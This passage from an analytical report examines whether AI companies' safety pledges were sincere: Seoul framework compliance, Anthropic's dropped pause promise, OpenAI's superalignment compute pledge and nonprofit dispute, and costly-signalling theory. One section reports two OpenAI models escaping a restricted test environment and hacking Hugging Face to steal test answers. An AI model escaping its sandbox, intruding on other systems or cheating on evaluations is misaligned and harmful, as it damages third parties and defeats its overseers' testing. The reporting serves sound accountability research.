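A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent, though both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Treaty researchers have the same problem telling screening from constraint. OpenAI may have met 25 of the 30 criteria because of its pledge, or it may have been doing most of those things already. The scores are a fair record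 of visible performance, but we can infer little from them about what any company intended in 2023.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks for severe risks. Four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise.

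It is easier to check whether a company has published a safety policy than whether the policy is good. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, included twelve companies in March 2025 and the same twelve in December.

| Status in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| **Published a framework** | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
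| **Published something else** | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| **Published neither** | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, most clearly missed the deadline. It had only a draft framework in March 2025 and published the full version in August, six months late.

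Zhang and colleagues count the other eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to honor the commitment. At least two of the eight, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had still not published a framework by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its index. The index covers only nine companies, and the remaining six of the eight are not among them.

No company joined the list between March and December 2025, which makes it hard to believe that the eight were just running late. They can't blame the cost either, since writing a framework is cheap by an AI company's standards. The most charitable explanation is that some of them stopped building the most capable models and decided that the promise no longer applied. Mistral, a French company, can't easily say that. When Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported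 the institute's failing grade for Mistral, the company replied that anyone can download its models, so its customers can add the safety controls they need. But Mistral was already releasing models this way when it signed in Seoul, so while its reply may be a good argument against the promise, it doesn't excuse making the promise and then ignoring it.

Twelve of the signatories published the document they had promised. That was easier than keeping their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

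### Weaker promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic risks from AI. For its July 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Some of the evidence came from a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best and could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades, and no company scored above a C+.

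The report's main findings say that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line. The detailed chapter attributes this judgment to individual reviewers. One criticized Anthropic for replacing its promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One wrote that OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements based on competitors' behavior, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid. Axios notes that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who share the institute's worries about advanced AI.

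Some of the four cases are stronger than others. Nobody disputes that Anthropic dropped its promise, since it announced the change itself in February 2026. OpenAI's framework still calls for a halt at the Critical level, so its commitment is fairly described as weakened, not voided. The judgments about Google DeepMind and Meta depend more on how one reads successive versions of their frameworks. Axios published a reply from Mistral but none from these four companies.

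A company that publishes a softer framework before its models reach a threshold has not yet failed to pause when it said it would, and it gives people some warning, unlike a company that breaks its promise in secret. But a pause that depends on what competitors do is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which made no such exception. The companies might answer that each of them sets its own thresholds and may revise them, though in that case the Seoul commitment never required much of them.

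According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Meta have put most of their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind are still working on theirs. But a company can improve its record either by carrying out more of its commitments or by revising them to promise less, and readers can't tell from a count of kept promises which it did.

### How the wording leaves room

The reviewers object to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in light of the risks that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI can do this only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developers' and gives reasons to support that claim.

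Suppose five companies refuse to help users make poisons, and each has a clause like this. A sixth then releases a model that will help anyone. A would-be poisoner can use that model, so each of the five can argue that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to the overall risk. The last condition requires their safeguards to remain stronger than the sixth company's, but they may be only slightly stronger. All five can therefore keep their promises even though the least careful developer has in effect set the standard for everyone.

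This escape clause makes OpenAI's promise less reliable, but the promise is harder to call insincere because OpenAI disclosed the clause. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge any change, which would give outsiders a date and a reason to check. The weak point is that OpenAI itself decides whether the overall risk has increased.

Google DeepMind's framework allows the release of a model only after the "appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable, but it gives no particular person or committee the final decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell whom to ask whether the company plans to keep its promise. Meta, by contrast, gives the final decision to its chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk.

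A company can always say it has kept an if-then promise if either the condition or the required response is unclear. xAI's framework sets numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, which is more than most of its competitors offer. But the institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of those limits to a decision about releasing the model, and called the limits "effectively non-binding". OpenAI's framework specifies what happens at the Critical level but describes that level mostly in words, with no clear link to particular test results.

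Even an ordinary word like "deploy" can be ambiguous. The Seoul signatories promised to assess the risks of a model before deploying it. Most people would take this to mean before the public can use it, but a company's own staff may use a model widely for weeks before then. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so OpenAI's answer may make it look worse than companies that did the same but didn't disclose it.

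Some narrower promises leave little room for interpretation, and companies have mostly kept them. In August 2024 Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its apps, the standing instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave, and promised to log any changes. By June 2026 it had done so for 13 models, although the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the published versions omit the descriptions of the tools a model can use. xAI made a similar promise after unauthorized changes to its chatbot's instructions caused two scandals in 2025. It published the instructions, but as of June 2026 it had not updated them since December 2025. These promises take little effort to keep, and a company that published false instructions would run a real risk of being caught, because users can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal the actual ones.

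### Did OpenAI pause because it had promised to?

In mid-July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. One was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was an unreleased research prototype. They hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. "We paused training," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast later that month.

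Nolan (2026), in *Has OpenAI already quietly hit pause on some AI development?*, asks whether OpenAI's pause was the one its Preparedness Framework requires. Safety experts told *Fortune* that the hack might have crossed the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI has promised to halt development until it has adequate safeguards. By the end of July, OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied this. Altman said OpenAI paused because it had to work out how to secure its test environments against models that could combine several unknown software flaws.

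If the prototype was Critical, OpenAI had to stop, and whether it kept its promise depends on how much it stopped and for how long. If the prototype was not Critical, OpenAI did more than it had promised. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart without knowing how OpenAI classified the model.

OpenAI's written statement is more specific but describes a smaller sacrifice. The company said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, restricted researchers' access to it, and never intended to release it, so it gave up a research tool rather than a product. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, warned that shutting down one model could be falsely reassuring, because models learn to cheat on tests from the way companies train them. The wider pause in training would have been the greater sacrifice, but Nolan does not report its length.

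Even a long pause might be weak evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, because a company with no framework could also have paused after its models attacked another business. Suppose 90 percent of sincere companies would pause after such an incident, and 70 percent of insincere ones would too, out of fear of lawsuits or another break-in. If the initial probability that a company was insincere were 30 percent, seeing it pause would lower that only to 25 percent. A pause before anything had gone wrong, in response to a test result that only the company had seen, would be far better evidence.

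When a model is unavailable to the public, outsiders also have to determine whether the company withdrew or withheld it to keep a commitment or because a government ordered it to. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security.

### Promises to judge later

Around mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three attached heavy conditions. Several well-funded companies in different countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company promised to go first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who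 would decide.

These promises resemble Artemis telling Calliope that she will hunt stag if everyone else does. A company that would never pause could make the same promise if it expected the others to refuse, since it wouldn't expect to have to pause. The conditions are stated openly, so a promise isn't insincere just because they are unlikely to be met. A sincere company should be trying to bring about an agreement, and its efforts to do so are the best available evidence that it would stop if the others did. The Hawaiian landlords, by contrast, made their promise less likely to come true by looking for other tenants.

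The evidence is mixed. A July 2026 letter asked the U.S. government to help build an international system for controlling the pace of AI development. Altman said that he agreed with many of its principles and that OpenAI researchers had helped draft it. But the institute found that reassuring public statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Observers should therefore record now what each company asks lawmakers for, and how many people it assigns to working out how to verify that a competitor has really stopped. Both will be much harder to reconstruct in five years.

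Other promises have dates or documents attached, and will be easier to judge if someone saves a copy of the current wording, because companies revise their frameworks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all updated theirs in April 2026.

| Promise in force in mid-2026 | What to record now | What would count against the company |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months | The date of each report and the risks it covers | Reports that stop, or get thinner as the models get stronger |
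| **Google DeepMind** will review its framework at least once a year | The April 2026 text, including each threshold | A threshold that moves just before a model would have reached it |
| **Meta** will publish a description of how it intends each of its most advanced models to behave | That its Muse Spark model had none in June 2026 | Later models released without one |
| **OpenAI** will acknowledge publicly if it adjusts its safeguards because of competitors | The safeguards on its present models | Weaker safeguards with no announcement |

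Most of these signs would show only that a company had failed to keep its promise. To judge whether it ever meant to keep it, an observer would also need to know what the company was doing in 2026. Meta, for instance, could say today who is writing the description of its models' behavior and when that person expects to finish. A dated record of its answer, or of its inability to give one, would help an observer judge its intent later.

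## Were the best-known abandoned AI promises insincere when made?

Three abandoned promises by AI companies left enough evidence to test: Anthropic's promise to pause, OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research, and its founders' promise to run it as a nonprofit. For each, we can ask what the company said and on what conditions, what it did to prepare, when and why it gave up, and what its internal records show. Nobody has proved that any of them was a lie. Anthropic prepared seriously for part of its promise, but may never have planned for the rest. At OpenAI, apparently nobody who controlled the computers had arranged to keep the computing pledge. The founders were probably sincere in 2015, but a private journal casts doubt on what they told their main donor two years later.

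### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put its own models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The company promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for the level its models were reaching.

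The policy was unusually specific about how a pause would work. Anthropic would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold, using tests designed to give warning before the model became dangerous. If a model failed and the safeguards weren't ready, staff would stop training and investigate. If the model had already exceeded the next risk level, they would lock down access to it and senior managers would consider deleting it.

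Whether the promise was sincere depends largely on what Anthropic meant to do if its competitors didn't stop. The first version of its policy said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary competition didn't seem to qualify. A footnote on how to measure risk said that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described the company's own policy as protocols "we are unilaterally adopting".

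The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), had a much wider escape clause, also in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then admit how dangerous AI had become, including its own models, and press the U.S. government to act. The list of most notable changes at the end of the policy doesn't mention the new clause, and describes the update as maintaining the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

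| Version | Main promise | What competitors' behavior could change |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0, September 2023** | Pause or delay if the required safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic may loosen its rules in an extreme emergency |
| **2.0, October 2024** | The same, with more flexible tests | Anthropic may lower its requirements if a reckless competitor reaches a threshold |
| **3.0, February 2026** | Keep the present safeguards, and publish safety goals and regular risk reports | Anthropic adopts stronger safeguards only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead |

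### What employees told outsiders

Anthropic's employees often described the promise as firmer than it was in the policy's second version. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who had helped draft the policy, defended it in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read it. He also thought there was a reasonable chance that the security requirements would force a pause.

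Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued to Hubinger at the time that the security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so they would never really stop the company. Hubinger conceded that this made them a relatively weak commitment to pause, but pointed out that Anthropic had also promised to set requirements for later levels.

After Anthropic dropped the promise, Habryka said that its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. Some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Hubinger replied that he had only claimed the policy stated clearly where the lines were, and had never said that Anthropic wouldn't move them. His original comments were mostly about what the policy contained, but a reader who asks when a company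 will pause, and is told that the conditions are very clear, will probably conclude that the company intends to pause when they are met.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects these exchanges and the replies of several employees. In the most candid reply, Drake Thomas said that early versions of the policy had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". He wrote that many employees, himself included, had nevertheless presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment. He also said there was no secret version of the policy that explained what "commitment" really meant. If he is right, the employees may have been like Dunmore's chief executive, who sincerely described an intention that her company had never formed.

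### What Anthropic built

Anthropic did prepare for level 3. The stricter safeguards it turned on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make a model harder to steal, and software that screens conversations for help with weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to trick without something like the policy. Many departments had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a public goal they would be embarrassed to miss.

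Building these safeguards doesn't show that Anthropic would have paused without them, because a company that badly wanted to avoid a pause would also have had a strong reason to build them.

Anthropic also changed some of the requirements. In the first version, it promised to define the tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model. In March 2025 it dropped that promise, saying that dangerous abilities don't come neatly grouped into levels. In May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees who could steal a model had little effect on the risks in question. Both explanations are reasonable, but the second change made the standard easier to meet just before it applied.

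The first version contained a more revealing promise, to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". A company that intends to pause has to know how it would pay its staff and suppliers while competitors moved ahead. A budget for a six-month pause, drawn up in 2023 or 2024, would be better evidence of sincerity than any safeguard, because a company that never expected to pause would have no reason to prepare one.

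### Why the promise went

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0, released on February 24, as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Its main argument is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

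However, Anthropic already had several strong competitors in September 2023, and the first version of the policy warned of a "race to the bottom". Competition is therefore a weak excuse, just as a high timber price would be for Hallam if the price had already been high when it made its pledge. The prospect of regulation is a better explanation, because it did change. In 2023 governments were holding summits and drafting rules, and Anthropic could hope that they would soon hold its competitors to similar standards. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged what the environment would look like by now.

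The promise was also about to become hard to keep. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or accepting restrictions that would slow the company almost as much. He also thought the threat of a pause was distorting the company's judgment of its own models.

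Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before it had to keep it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, says that the situation Anthropic fears, in which careful developers stop and careless ones don't, "has not yet arisen". A company that cared only about appearances might have kept the promise while it required nothing and dropped it once it applied. Mowshowitz, who thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, gives it credit for admitting the change in advance. But that admission in 2026 is weak evidence of what the company intended in 2023.

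Thomas recalls that staff were discussing something like version 3 as early as January 2025, and Karnofsky was pushing for it by February. Anthropic then published two more versions, in March and May, that still contained the promise to pause. An organization that repeats a promise restates its intention to keep it, so these versions could have been insincere even if the first was not. That depends on when the people with authority decided to drop the promise. A discussion among staff isn't a decision, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before version 3 was released.

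### Sincere, or conditional from the start?

On the most favorable reading, Anthropic's leaders firmly intended in 2023 to stop if they had to, but they hadn't looked far enough ahead. They expected to build the safeguards in time and hoped that governments would make other developers do the same. Then the later safeguards proved harder than expected, and the regulation didn't come. On this reading, the promise to pause was sincere but later abandoned, although it may have been reckless.

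The least favorable reading is that Anthropic's leaders meant all along to pause only if their main competitors did too, which doesn't require anyone to have planned to break the promise. This condition was nearly disclosed in the second version, though a footnote is an odd place for the most important condition. In the first version it would have been an important undisclosed condition. If there was a 10 percent chance that competitors would pause, there was at most a 10 percent chance that Anthropic would, however likely its readers thought a pause was.

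Anthropic stood to gain from the stronger impression. Thomas accepts that the policy helped recruit people who worried about AI, though he thinks talk of not advancing the technology helped more.

Karnofsky's defense supports parts of both readings. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic, and says he never expected them to lead to a substantial voluntary pause. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards and to give regulators something to copy. In its introduction to the idea, published a week after Anthropic's policy, METR suggested an escape clause for companies whose competitors rushed ahead. Karnofsky says Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, and that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known people would treat it as fixed. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for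 the impression that it had bound itself.

Karnofsky has been consistent, as even Habryka agrees. But his testimony is about his own hopes, and he wasn't one of the people who adopted the policy for Anthropic. The right to revise is also a weaker defense than it looks, because few readers would have taken it to cover removing the pause. Any company can revise a voluntary pledge, so readers will allow for changes that reflect new evidence and better tests. The first version encouraged this reading by saying that Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental.

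Anthropic's account makes the defense even harder to sustain. In its July 2026 policy, the company says that the previous policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That fairly describes the first version, but the second had a footnote about what other developers do. Anthropic has therefore described the old promise as unconditional to explain why it had to go, while the new policy's main author has described it as conditional to explain why dropping it was not a betrayal.

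Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research institute GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change worried them less than it worried others, partly because they "already thought it was unlikely Anthropic would actually pause" and partly because of the escape clause. Their doubts show that a careful reader could discount the promise, but not that Anthropic was insincere, since people often doubt sincere promises. Williams and Freund also say that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

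The public evidence fits an abandoned commitment somewhat better than a planned deception. The company spent heavily on the safeguards, one of the policy's drafters publicly predicted that a pause might happen, and the wider escape clause appeared only after a year. None of this shows that the leaders were ever prepared to pause alone for long. Four kinds of record would help to settle it:

- the minutes of the 2023 board meeting that approved the policy, especially any discussion of competitors
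- financial plans that allowed for a pause
- what the company told investors about the chance of one
- the drafting history of the 2024 footnote, including whether its authors thought they were changing the policy or writing down what they had always meant

Critics had accused Anthropic of something similar before. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, says that employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released some of the most capable models in the world, and people there denied that it had ever promised not to. Mowshowitz had the same impression as Bloom but allows that Anthropic may not strictly have promised anything. Habryka says that most of the evidence is in private conversations. Without an agreed wording, nobody can say what the conditions were or who had the authority to make the promise,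 so the dispute doesn't prove that Anthropic was insincere. But by 2023 the company had reason to know how easily listeners took its employees' assurances as commitments.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team that would try to learn within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It called this work superalignment. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior researcher, would lead the team. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

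The wording of the promise allows the team to receive very different amounts of computing power from year to year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and so promised the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled that every year, the team's share would fall from 5 percent in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth. OpenAI could also give the team almost nothing for three years and the rest at the end. Many people nevertheless understood this as a promise to use a fifth of the company's computing power for safety.

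In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A few days later *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team's share had never come close to 20 percent.

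Sam Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That summer he said the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company, "as we said last july". But the original pledge was for research on one problem and came out of a fixed stock of computing power. The new one covered anything the company counted as safety, which could include work that any commercial product needs, such as filtering harmful requests. OpenAI might well have kept the second promise while breaking the first.

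It is plausible that OpenAI meant to keep the pledge in July 2023 and gave it up over the winter. Customers wanted more of ChatGPT than the company could easily supply, and the computers serving them were unavailable for research. In November, Sutskever, the team's most powerful supporter, joined the other directors who tried to remove Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board, so he could no longer do much for the team.

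But rising demand is a weaker excuse here than it would be for most promises, because OpenAI had promised a share of computing power it had already secured. Later events could make that share harder to give up, but the company already had what it needed to keep the promise. The announcement was also a job advertisement, and the promise of so much computing power would attract the researchers OpenAI wanted to hire. A company could get that benefit without deciding when the team would receive its share or who would have to make do with less.

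If *Fortune*'s sources were right, the pledge resembles Dunmore's more than Pryce's. Sutskever and Leike surely meant it, since they had built their plans around it, but it is unclear whether anyone who could allocate the computers had agreed to set some aside. A schedule from July 2023 with amounts and dates would be strong evidence of sincerity, even if OpenAI later abandoned it. Without one, the dates of the refusals matter most. Refusals that began within weeks would suggest that the company had never planned to deliver, while a start after November would fit the company having changed its mind.

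### OpenAI's nonprofit and Musk v. Altman

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave it tens of millions of dollars. In 2019, a year after he left the board, OpenAI created a profit-making arm, which took billions of dollars from Microsoft and other investors. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a more conventional company, in which the nonprofit kept control and a stake of about a quarter. Musk had already sued, arguing that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two other founders, had taken his money for a charity and used it to build a business.

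The lawsuit revealed what the founders wrote to each other and to themselves at the time, which outsiders almost never see. The early messages mostly support their sincerity. In May 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that the technology could belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", while the people working on it would receive startup-like pay if it succeeded. That November, Musk wrote that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it might work better. The founders were openly discussing a mixture of charity and profit before OpenAI existed. They then chose a nonprofit and ran OpenAI as one for more than three years. Nothing in this looks like a plan to convert it later. But they hadn't agreed that it must stay a nonprofit forever, and the announcement didn't say that it would.

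The autumn of 2017 is harder to explain. By then the founders had concluded that they needed far more money than donors would give, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted majority ownership and control, at least at first, and the others refused. In September he told them either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

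That November, Brockman wrote in his journal that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a profit-making company with a stated social purpose.) In other entries, he wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him, and wondered how he himself could become a billionaire.

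Musk's lawyers treated the journal as close to a confession. They read it as showing that Brockman and Altman wanted a for-profit company without Musk, knew he would stop giving if he found out, and let him believe they had chosen the nonprofit. Brockman had recognized that telling Musk they had chosen it would be a lie. In January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, cited the journal when she ruled that the case should go to trial.

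OpenAI replied that Musk had picked out phrases from private thoughts Brockman wrote down under pressure. It said Brockman was weighing several possibilities, including accepting Musk's terms, and that the entry about lying shows him trying not to make a promise he might break. OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had wanted a profit-making company himself, if he controlled it, and had later proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. This last argument bears more on whether Musk was deceived than on whether the others were honest, and it doesn't settle even that, because someone who would have accepted one profit-making company can still be misled about plans for another.

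Both sides' readings of the journal could be largely true. It suggests that in November 2017 Brockman had not decided to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, which is different from having decided to convert it. OpenAI created its profit-making arm 16 months later, not three, so there was time for an honest change of mind. But a person who tells a donor "we are committed" while still undecided conveys an intention he doesn't have. The question is therefore what the founders told Musk after Brockman wrote those lines, and whether Musk gave more money because of it. Brockman was also only one of several people who would have had to agree to a conversion, so notes or messages from Altman and the other directors in the same weeks would matter at least as much as his journal.

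The trial ended in May 2026 with a finding that Musk had brought his claims too late, so it didn't settle whether anyone had deceived him. An appeal against that finding would have to begin with what Musk knew and when. A court would need to decide what the founders had intended only if he won on that point.

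## Which commitment designs make insincerity costly?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI its promise of computing power, without having to pay anyone. If each company had stood to lose something by breaking its word, outsiders could have learned more about its intentions when it made the promise. But such a penalty can deter honest companies as well as liars, because honest companies know that they sometimes fail.

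Suppose being believed is worth *B* to a company. If it breaks its promise, someone detects this with probability *d*, and it then pays a penalty *F*. Insincere promisers break their promises with probability *p* and sincere ones with the lower probability *q*. A pledge is then worth *B* − *pdF* to an insincere promiser and *B* − *qdF* to a sincere one. Only the sincere will pledge if the first figure is negative and the second is positive, which means that

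*B*/(*pd*) < *F* < *B*/(*qd*)

For the furniture makers, let *B* be $10 million, *d* 0.5, *p* 0.9 and *q* 0.3. The penalty must then lie between about $22 million and $67 million. At $40 million, Pryce expects to pay 0.9 × 0.5 × 40, or $18 million, for a gain of $10 million, so it does not pledge. Hallam expects to pay $6 million, so it still gains $4 million by pledging. The retailer can now believe every pledge it receives, whereas it learned nothing when there was no penalty and all 100 makers pledged.

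If the chance of detection falls to 0.1, the range rises to $111–333 million, and a penalty of $40 million deters nobody. At the original chance of detection, the range narrows when honest makers often fail. If they expect the price of certified wood to double, and *q* rises to 0.8, the penalty has to be between $22 million and $25 million. The retailer could hardly set it that precisely, because it doesn't know exactly what being believed is worth to each maker. Even with *q* at 0.3, no single penalty works if that value varies from $10 million to $30 million. Deterring an insincere maker with $30 million to gain takes a penalty above $67 million, which would also deter a sincere maker with $10 million to gain.

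An escape clause tied to a published timber price would excuse honest makers for failures they can't avoid. It would also excuse Pryce in the same years, so the penalty for the remaining breaches would have to be larger.

The calculation also treats Pryce's behavior as fixed, but a large penalty might change it. Suppose certified wood would cost Pryce an extra $8 million in all. With a $40 million penalty and an even chance of detection, breaking the pledge costs $20 million on average, so Pryce does better to pledge, buy the wood and keep the remaining $2 million. Both makers pledge again, but this time Pryce also intends from the first day to keep its pledge, if only because of the penalty. The retailer gets its certified tables even though it learns nothing about Pryce's character.

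### Paying now or paying later

Political scientists have studied costly promises mostly through threats of war. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to show resolve. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they back down, for instance by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. They sink costs when they spend money up front, for instance by mobilizing troops.

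Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes these two types by when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Separating the two questions gives two more types. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can offset them by following through. For example, someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more believable if their bags are already packed, because the packing is wasted effort only if they stay.

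Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults, who read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory. Each person learned that the threat carried one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was "extremely costly". They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Type of cost | When X pays | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
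| **Sunk** | Now, whatever it does later | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| **Tied hands** | Later, only if it backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| **Installment** | Later, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| **Reducible** | Now, but it recovers the cost by following through | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small costs made a threat more credible only if they were reducible. For the other types, a cost of 2 was no better than none, perhaps because a small cost suggests that the sender wasn't willing to bear a larger one. The comparison between types is less reliable. Threats with no cost should be equally believable across types, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the descriptions must have mattered. The experiment also measured what people believe, which may differ from what a cost actually reveals.

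The furniture makers show why the types differ. If every maker who pledges must first spend $5 million on an advertising campaign about forests, Hallam and Pryce each still gain $5 million, so both pledge. If the campaign costs $12 million, neither does. A sunk cost separates them only if Hallam gains more from being believed, perhaps because it expects to keep the retailer's business for longer. It works better to require a $40 million deposit, which the maker loses if someone proves a breach. The deposit costs Pryce $18 million on average and Hallam $6 million, the same as the penalty, but Pryce can't escape it by refusing to pay or going bankrupt. The deposit must earn interest for the maker. At 5 percent a year, seven years without interest would cost Hallam $14 million, more than the pledge is worth.

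*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI. For example, it counts public commitments to test models as tying hands, licensing requirements and investment in testing facilities as sunk costs, continuing verification of AI systems as an installment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. The brief warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that the openness a signal requires can conflict with privacy and security.

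Classifying a promise as one that ties a company's hands is useful, but it doesn't show how large the cost of breaking the promise is. A public commitment to test models constrains a company only if somebody will punish it for not testing. Jiang and colleagues found almost no punishment for missed emissions targets, so AI companies may also face little punishment for breaking their commitments.

### What makes a good hostage

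Medieval rulers sometimes secured a promise by handing over a child as a hostage. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) used this idea to explain commercial contracts in which one side risks more than the other.

In an invented example of the model, a retailer orders a batch of tables. The maker must spend $10,000 on tools that are useless for anything else, then $30,000 to make the batch. By the delivery date, the tables may be worth anything from nothing to $100,000 to the retailer, which can cancel before the maker produces them. To break even, the maker has to charge $50,000. At that price the retailer cancels half the time. The other half of the time, the maker earns $20,000 over its production costs, so it averages $10,000 per order, which just covers the tools. But the retailer will also cancel if the tables are worth $40,000 to it, even though they would cost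 only $30,000 to make.

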